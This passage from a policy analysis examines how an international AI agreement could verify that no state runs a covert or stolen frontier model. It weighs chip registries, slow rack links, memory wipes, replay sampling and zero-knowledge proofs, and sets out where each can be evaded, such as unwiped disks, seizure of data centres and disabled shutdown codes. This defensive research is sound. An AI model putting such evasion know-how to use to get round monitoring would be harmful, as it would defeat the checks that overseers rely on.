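|---|---|---|---|
| Medium fleet | 4 hours | 3 minutes | 18 days |
| Large fleet | 9 days | 2 hours | 2.5 years |

As before, these times assume that the work splits perfectly. They also assume that the chips keep running, which Plan A tries to prevent. The US would put its new data centers in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. The chips would stop unless the rival country kept sending them a code. Kokotajlo expects that if one side moved to annex the other's data centers, the staff would destroy the chips first.

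To run its covert model on its own declared chips, a state would therefore have to defeat the codes in advance, get the weights past guards who search people for storage drives, and then hold off an attack in a foreign country. Davidson thinks it might manage this by secretly disabling the shutdown mechanism and flying in troops. The work would take two hours, so a rival that took days to respond would be too late.

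The rival might also decide not to respond. Destroying the data centers would wipe out much of both sides' economies, and Davidson fears that neither side would do it. The critic of Plan A adds that a missile launch shows up on radar, whereas experts would disagree about whether a rival's AI had become dangerous. Such disagreement is a serious problem for deterring secret research on lawful chips, but it matters less for an open seizure, since troops at a data center are as easy to recognize as a missile. Kokotajlo concedes that governments might hesitate over a moderate risk, but he expects them to act if they believed a rival was about to disempower them.

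If they did act, hidden chips would matter more, but stored chips would limit the increase. Davidson says countries would also hold chips in storage, out of the rival's reach, in amounts that match what they owned before the deal. China's share is 8%. If the stored chips equaled the scenario's original 200 million H100e, China would have 16 million, and the large hidden fleet would add only 3% to that.

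Hidden inference compute therefore stops being the limit when a state can run its covert model on rented chips without anyone identifying it, or on seized chips for longer than the times in the table. A state that plans to do either needs hidden chips mainly to obtain and test the model. If it has stolen the weights, a few hidden servers may be enough, and the limit is then how quickly its rivals can cut off the lawful chips.

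## Should verification cover deployment as well as training?

A state can run a covert model on lawful chips as well as hidden ones, so inspectors can't work out how much compute is available to the model just by counting missing chips. They also need to know what the declared data centers are running. Most existing rules don't require anyone to tell them, because they regulate the development of models rather than their use.

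### Three places to draw the line

The lightest approach regulates only training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the main legal thresholds. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. An American executive order, since revoked, required companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶. Neither imposes any requirements on inference.

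An international agreement could turn declared sites into "inference-only" data centers, where the links between racks are too slow for training. Rodriguez and Cox say engineers could start building kits now to convert existing sites. They also mention a rule requiring companies to use 80% of their compute to serve customers and 20% for R&D, which would roughly reverse Anthropic's split in early 2026. IFP suggests that if automated AI research became dangerous, governments should encourage companies to move chips from research to inference, so that more people benefit from existing models.

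A broader approach also checks which models run and at what scale. In a July 2025 report for the think tank RAND, Baker and colleagues divide this work into four checks. Inspectors confirm that declared models and their outputs were produced as the owner says, that the models pass any required tests, that known data centers have no unexplained use, and that there are no secret data centers. One possible rule would let a state deploy a frontier model widely only after testing whether it helps people get weapons of mass destruction. The report covers uses of thousands of chips over several months, so its checks would apply to the medium fleet but not to the small one.

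The strictest approach is to cap the total number of chips. The same chips train and run models, so a cap limits both without inspectors having to tell them apart, but it also limits all the useful applications of AI.

### MIRI's draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), combines parts of all three approaches. MIRI is a nonprofit that wants governments to halt work toward AI far smarter than people. The draft agreement bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations, or more than 10²³ if they further train an existing model. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who may examine its code and data.

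Each country would have 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100e into declared sites. It would then send the coalition a register of the chips in them, with serial numbers where they exist, and update it every 90 days. A council led by the two countries could also cap yearly chip production at enough to replace old chips and expand modestly.

Existing models could keep running, including the 50 to 100 that had already passed 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025. At declared sites, inspectors would mainly check that the chips weren't training anything forbidden. If the inspectors could not get enough assurance of this, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

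Scher and colleagues focused on training because verifying that nobody is making a new model is much easier than verifying that an existing one isn't doing dangerous work. In August 2025 they judged that running the models available then would do little to advance superintelligence. But they accept that once a model could cause a catastrophe just by running, governments must control inference too. Such a model looks closer after a year in which models broke a candidate signature scheme and chose small AI experiments better than human experts did.

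### What an unregistered site can still run

In April 2026, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* added a second threshold, which requires a cluster to be registered if its chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory between them, the amount in 16 H100s. The change is meant to prevent secret training across many small sites. MIRI estimates that such training would cost nearly twice as much and need five times as many sites under the new rule.

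The memory threshold also limits inference, though MIRI did not add it for that reason. At half a byte per parameter, a model with more than about 2.5 trillion parameters does not fit in the fast memory of an unregistered site. Kimi K3, which needs 1,400 gigabytes, is slightly too large.

For newer chips, memory is the tighter of the two limits. An H200 computes as fast as an H100 but has 141 gigabytes of memory, so an owner may keep nine unregistered instead of 16. A GB300 has 288 gigabytes, which lowers the number from six to four. By the earlier estimates, four GB300s could run about 105 copies of a model the size of Kimi K2.6, compared with about 170 copies under the old definition. Sixteen H100s are still below both limits and could run about 30 copies. The draft forbids using unregistered chips for prohibited training but not for running a model.

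A fixed threshold also allows more work every year. If the computing needed for a given quality falls 2.5-fold a year, then in three years 16 chips will do the work that 250 do today. To keep the permitted work constant, the coalition would by then have to lower the threshold to a single chip. Scher and colleagues expect the threshold to change and mention eight chips as a possible next step. But they think sites with 10,000 chips are probably fairly easy to find and are unsure about sites with 1,000. Below 100, they expect the search to become quite difficult.

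### What a rule on training misses

A limit on training misses light adaptation of an existing model, as well as weight theft. Training Kimi K2.6 on another billion tokens takes a fiftieth of the operations that would trigger monitoring under the draft agreement.

Long reasoning weakens the link between training compute and ability, as Ord argued in 2025. In *The Inference Gap*, Caparelli Piochi gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, which took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations to train, about a third of the European threshold, and matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1. Caparelli Piochi proposes that developers declare the most reasoning a deployed model may use on one request, and that evaluators test for dangerous abilities at that level. This would improve the rules for declared models, but a state would not declare a covert one.

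Better training methods cause a similar problem. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, so a fixed threshold lets through better models every year. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, so the revoked American rule would have missed them.

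The largest gap is that a state could run a stolen model on its declared chips. It doesn't need to train the model, so a site that can only run models is enough. If nobody checks which model is running there, the state has little need for hidden chips.

### How much slower does training have to be?

The AI Futures Project's 80% range for the share of the world's compute that China could hide starts at 0.1%. This figure suggests how strictly inspectors need to restrict training on the chips they do monitor. Suppose that hidden chips make up a share u of the total and train at full speed, while the restrictions make training on declared chips s times slower. Then

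forbidden training capacity = u + (1 − u) ÷ s.

The table gives the result as a share of what all the world's chips could do without restrictions. It assumes the worst case, in which every declared chip takes part in the violation.

| Slowdown on declared chips | 0.1% hidden | 1.4% hidden |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 10 times | 10% | 11% |
| 100 times | 1.1% | 2.4% |
| 1,000 times | 0.2% | 1.5% |
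| 10,000 times | 0.11% | 1.41% |

If 0.1% of chips are hidden, slowing training on the declared chips a thousandfold reduces their contribution to about the same level as the hidden chips'. Slowing it another tenfold would cut the total by less than half, so any further effort should go into finding hidden chips. A thousandfold slowdown is therefore a sensible target only if the search for hidden chips goes very well. If 1.4% of chips stay hidden, a 70-fold slowdown is enough to make the two contributions equal.

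The same reasoning gives a target for deployment. If inspectors can't account for a share e of the work on declared chips,

forbidden inference capacity = u + (1 − u) × e.

If nobody checks which models run, e is 100%, however much the restrictions slow training. Suppose China has an eighth of the scenario's 200 million H100e, or 25 million. If inspectors could not account for 1% of the work on those chips, the gap would equal 250,000 H100e, half the large hidden fleet. Inspectors would have to account for all but 2% of the work to limit the gap to the size of the large fleet, and all but 0.04% to limit it to the size of the medium fleet.

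A cap on chips makes this easier. If the world had only 10 million H100e and China still had an eighth of them, inspectors could leave 0.8% of China's computing work unexplained before the unexplained compute matched that of the medium fleet.

### What each tool can show about inference

| Tool | What inspectors do | What they can conclude about inference |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Count chips and match serial numbers | The largest number of copies the declared chips could run |
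| Workload classification | Measure power, heat and data traffic | Whether the chips are probably running a model or training one |
| Limits on links between racks | Replace fast cables with slow ones | Ordinary large-scale training would be very slow |
| Memory wipe | Have the owner overwrite all memory, then reload approved files | The wiped memory held no other model at that moment |
| Replay | Record traffic and run a random sample of it again | The declared model wrote the sampled answers |
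| Approved list | Compare the declared model's digital fingerprint with a list | The declared model is a permitted one |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Ask the owner for a mathematical proof about a sampled answer | The declared model wrote it, without the owner revealing the weights |

Registries, power meters and slow links don't identify the model. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think that even telling training from inference by power use alone would be hard when the owner is a determined state. It might become feasible if inspectors briefly saw the code and learned what each job looks like. A forbidden model and a permitted one of the same size draw about the same power, so meters are unlikely ever to distinguish them.

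### Slow links and memory wipes

Scher and Thiergart regard limits on racks' data links as especially promising. Racks training a model together ordinarily exchange updates to its weights every few seconds, while in inference nearly all that has to enter or leave a rack is text. A rack running 3,600 standard agents with medium prompts reads and writes about 13 megabytes of text a second, or perhaps 4 after compression. In August 2026, participants in an online discussion of Plan A's verification considered a limit of 10 megabytes a second per rack. At that speed, sending one full update for a trillion-parameter model, at one byte per parameter, would take 28 hours.

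Nobody in the discussion could say how much this would slow training overall, because researchers have hardly studied training over very slow links at frontier scale. Inspectors could conclude that standard methods would not work, but could not yet estimate the slowdown.

Slow links also help with deployment if inspectors combine them with memory wipes. Loading the 500 gigabytes of Kimi K2.6 at 10 megabytes a second takes about 14 hours. If inspectors wiped every rack more often than that and reloaded only approved weights through a separate fast connection, they could be fairly confident that no unapproved model of that size was running. They could not be as confident about small models, because one with 30 billion parameters takes up 15 gigabytes and would load in 25 minutes.

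Whether this is practical depends on how long a wipe takes. samdorey's *Memory Wipes* reports tests by the engineering company Amodo Design. The owner's machine fills its memory with numbers calculated from a starting value that the inspectors supply. The inspectors then ask for the numbers at random locations and allow too little time for the machine to recalculate them. The machine can answer reliably only if these numbers fill its memory, leaving no room for anything else.

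The company tested the method on a small hobby computer and measured its speed on Nvidia H200s. Based on those measurements, samdorey estimates that wiping everything but the disks in one tray of a GB200 rack would take about 43 minutes. If inspectors wiped all the trays at once every 14 hours, the rack would lose about 5% of its working time. Wiping the disks too would raise the estimate to about 24 hours. The test disk was advertised at 4,000 megabytes a second but averaged about 160 once its fast section filled up. One participant in the August discussion also interpreted the results to mean that more than 100 terabytes per rack would remain unwiped, in disk space that the operating system normally can't reach. Until data centers move the disks out of the racks, inspectors can draw firm conclusions only about the faster memory.

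### Replay and approved lists

Replay gives more direct evidence about deployment. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes how rival governments could use it without showing each other their data. Devices on the cables record all traffic and give the inspectors a short code, called a hash, for each piece. The hash doesn't reveal the contents, but it no longer matches if the owner later changes them. Inspectors pick some hashes at random, and the owner, who keeps the records, feeds the matching ones into a sealed computer room with no outside connection. Machines there run the declared model on the same input, compare its answers with the recorded ones, and report only what both sides agreed to disclose, such as whether an approved model wrote the text.

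Plan A would also use lists of approved weights and inference code. A state that secretly adapted a permitted model would fail this check too, because the adapted copy would often give different answers.

Random sampling keeps the work small. If a share e of answers comes from an unapproved model and inspectors check n of them,

chance of sampling at least one = 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ.

Inspectors need about 7,500 samples to have a 95% chance of sampling a violation that makes up 0.04% of the traffic. The design in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* would screen millions of workloads a day. According to a calculation in the August discussion, replay equipment with 1% of a site's computing power could check one computation in 1,000, even if it ran ten times less efficiently than the original chips.

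Innocent errors are a harder problem than sampling. The same model can give slightly different answers to the same question, because chips round differently when they do calculations in a different order. In current prototypes, about 1% of honest outputs fail to match. In 7,500 samples, that would mean 75 false alarms alongside three real violations. Inspectors could conclude that at least about 98% of the traffic came from approved models, which would rule out a violation the size of the large fleet but not one the size of the medium fleet.

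Software that always does the arithmetic in the same order would remove most of these errors. DeepSeek and Thinking Machines, another AI company, already use such software in training, and Thinking Machines puts the loss of speed at about 5%. Governments would still need a procedure for handling the remaining mismatches, because the agreement would soon collapse if they treated every mismatch as cheating, and the checks would deter nobody if they excused them all.

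### Mathematical proofs and secure chips

With a zero-knowledge proof, an owner can prove that a particular model produced an answer without revealing the weights. In a small test described in the August discussion, producing the proof took over a million times as long as running the model. Inspectors could still use such proofs by requesting them for a random sample of tokens, although most writers consider them too slow. A site that set aside 0.1% of its computing power for proofs could prove one token in a billion. A thousand standard agents write 3 billion tokens a day, so inspectors would check an average of three a day. If a forbidden model were writing the agents' tokens, inspectors would have a 95% chance of noticing on the first day.

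Another participant, who had consulted specialists, replied that each proof may also have to cover all the earlier tokens in the context. With 10,000 earlier tokens, the site could prove only one token in 10 trillion, and inspectors would expect to challenge a token from the thousand agents once every nine years. The first participant thought a proof could treat the model's stored record of the earlier text as an input and avoid the extra computation. If so, zero-knowledge proofs might already be efficient enough to use, but the test models were tiny and the two participants did not settle the question.

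*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that gives up some certainty to produce proofs in milliseconds instead of minutes. Two models whose answers differ enough must also differ in their internal calculations, so checking a few of those calculations shows which model probably ran. Another version has two servers do the same work and assumes that at least one is honest. Rival governments could each supply a server, but both servers would then need the model's weights.

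Secure chips could in principle report what they run. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the security features on current AI chips don't yet cover jobs spread over several chips, so they can't be used for large models such as Kimi K2.6, which needs at least seven H100s. Ansari expects inference on secured chips to be ready in two to three years if cloud companies choose to offer it, and zero-knowledge proofs in five to ten years.

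Ansari rated 20 ways of governing inference and found that 15 already have some commercial version, such as counting each customer's tokens. These work when the company running the model cooperates. None was adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. The ratings are mostly one person's judgment, although a second rater gave the same rating for five of the seven checked.

The verification field is also very small. IFP writes that barely 50 people in the world work on its technical side, even by optimistic measures. Baker and colleagues found plausible answers to every practical problem they identified, but engineers still have to build much of the equipment and try to break it.

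### Money, privacy and useful work

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* aims to keep the total cost of verification below 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1%. IFP says a modern rack can cost more than $3 million. At $3 million per rack, verification at a site with 1,000 racks would cost $300 million at the 10% limit and $30 million at 1%. Companies that spend tens of billions of dollars a year on chips can afford that. Developing the tools costs much less, and IFP thinks an ideal test cluster might cost tens of millions of dollars.

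Privacy is a more serious objection, because checking inference may expose conversations with millions of people, rather than one company's project as in a check on training. Sealed computer rooms reduce the risk. Designers estimate that physical isolation could limit any leak to about a kilobit a second, at which rate a trillion-parameter model would take 250 years to leak. But a conversation of 1,000 tokens would leak in about half a minute, and the description of a valuable new algorithm could leak as quickly.

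Astral Codex Ten responds to fears of a surveillance state by pointing out that chip rules would not affect ordinary phones and laptops, since a single H100 costs about $40,000. This addresses worries about registering chips but doesn't fully address worries about verifying deployment, because people use those phones to talk to models in the data centers that inspectors would monitor.

How much privacy people lose depends on the rule being verified. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes an approved model doing forbidden work, such as running a deception campaign, as the hardest violation to detect. Detecting it requires a person or machine to examine what the model wrote. Inspectors looking for a covert model only need to know which model ran and how much it wrote, so the sealed machines can compare answers without reporting their contents. An agreement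 about covert models should therefore check only those two facts, unless governments have a separate reason to police what a model is used for.

Verification would still disrupt some useful work. A limit of 10 megabytes a second per rack is enough for text, but a rack could send only about 16 high-definition video streams at once, at roughly 5 megabits a second each. The limit would also affect agents that watch a screen or control a robot. If inspectors had to switch off every site they could not verify, a delay in developing verification tools would shut down all AI services at those sites, including those used by hospitals and companies.

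The MIRI draft allows inspectors less access to sensitive places such as military and intelligence sites, which makes it easier for governments to sign. But a state would be most likely to run a covert model at these sites. Wherever inspectors have only a register and a power meter, they should assume that the chips can run any model that fits on them.

Checks on declared data centers would stop a state from running hundreds of thousands of forbidden agents there, but they would not cover small unregistered sites or the chips embedded in drones. A state could still use a model at a small site to find a software flaw or a weakness in a cipher.

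Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping dangerous weights inside a well-guarded data center and monitoring that site closely, so inspectors wouldn't have to check every computer that might run them. IFP quotes a RAND estimate of $37 million to $50 million for a first secure facility of this kind, and $277 million to $345 million for a large one. This may be the best use of money against theft, since one guarded building is easier to watch than all the places a stolen copy could go. Guarding a site can't help with weights that have already leaked or that a state trained itself.

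The case for checking deployment at large declared sites is strong once forbidden models exist, because a state that can run them on its lawful chips has little need for hidden ones. The case is weaker if the agreement is made before anyone has such a model. Governments could then start with registers and slow links while engineers improve replay.

### Witnesses and visible effects

If governments want an agreement before the technical tools are ready, IFP expects intelligence agencies to play a large part. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs and staff interviews relatively simple to start, but they are unsure how well these would work against a state.

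Witnesses can tell inspectors what a model is for, which meters can't measure. MIRI's draft would protect and reward people who report violations, and would let the United States and China inspect a suspicious site at short notice. MIRI argues that secret training across many small sites would need technicians at tens of thousands of locations, and that some of them would reveal it. Running a stolen model takes far fewer people, so a lack of reports is weaker evidence that no one is doing it.

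A year without a report from an insider is weaker evidence against a small covert program than against a large one, and the earlier formula for keeping a secret shows how much weaker. Suppose inspectors think there is a 10% chance that a state has a covert program, and each insider has a 1 in 10,000 chance of revealing it in a year. If such a program would have 20,000 insiders, a year without a report should lower the inspectors' estimate to about 1.5%. With 200 insiders, it should fall only to 9.8%.

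Inspectors can also look for the effects of a covert model, such as unusually cheap exports or a sudden series of skilled computer break-ins. These signs come late and rarely identify a model. They may be harder to interpret than the AI-run attacks of 2025 and 2026. Anthropic could study many of those attacks because the attackers used its service, but no outside company keeps records of a covert model's work.

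Such signs may still justify a visit to a particular building. Inspectors may never learn which model its chips ran, because the staff can erase the weights in minutes. But if they find more than 16 H100e of unregistered chips, the chips are themselves a violation.
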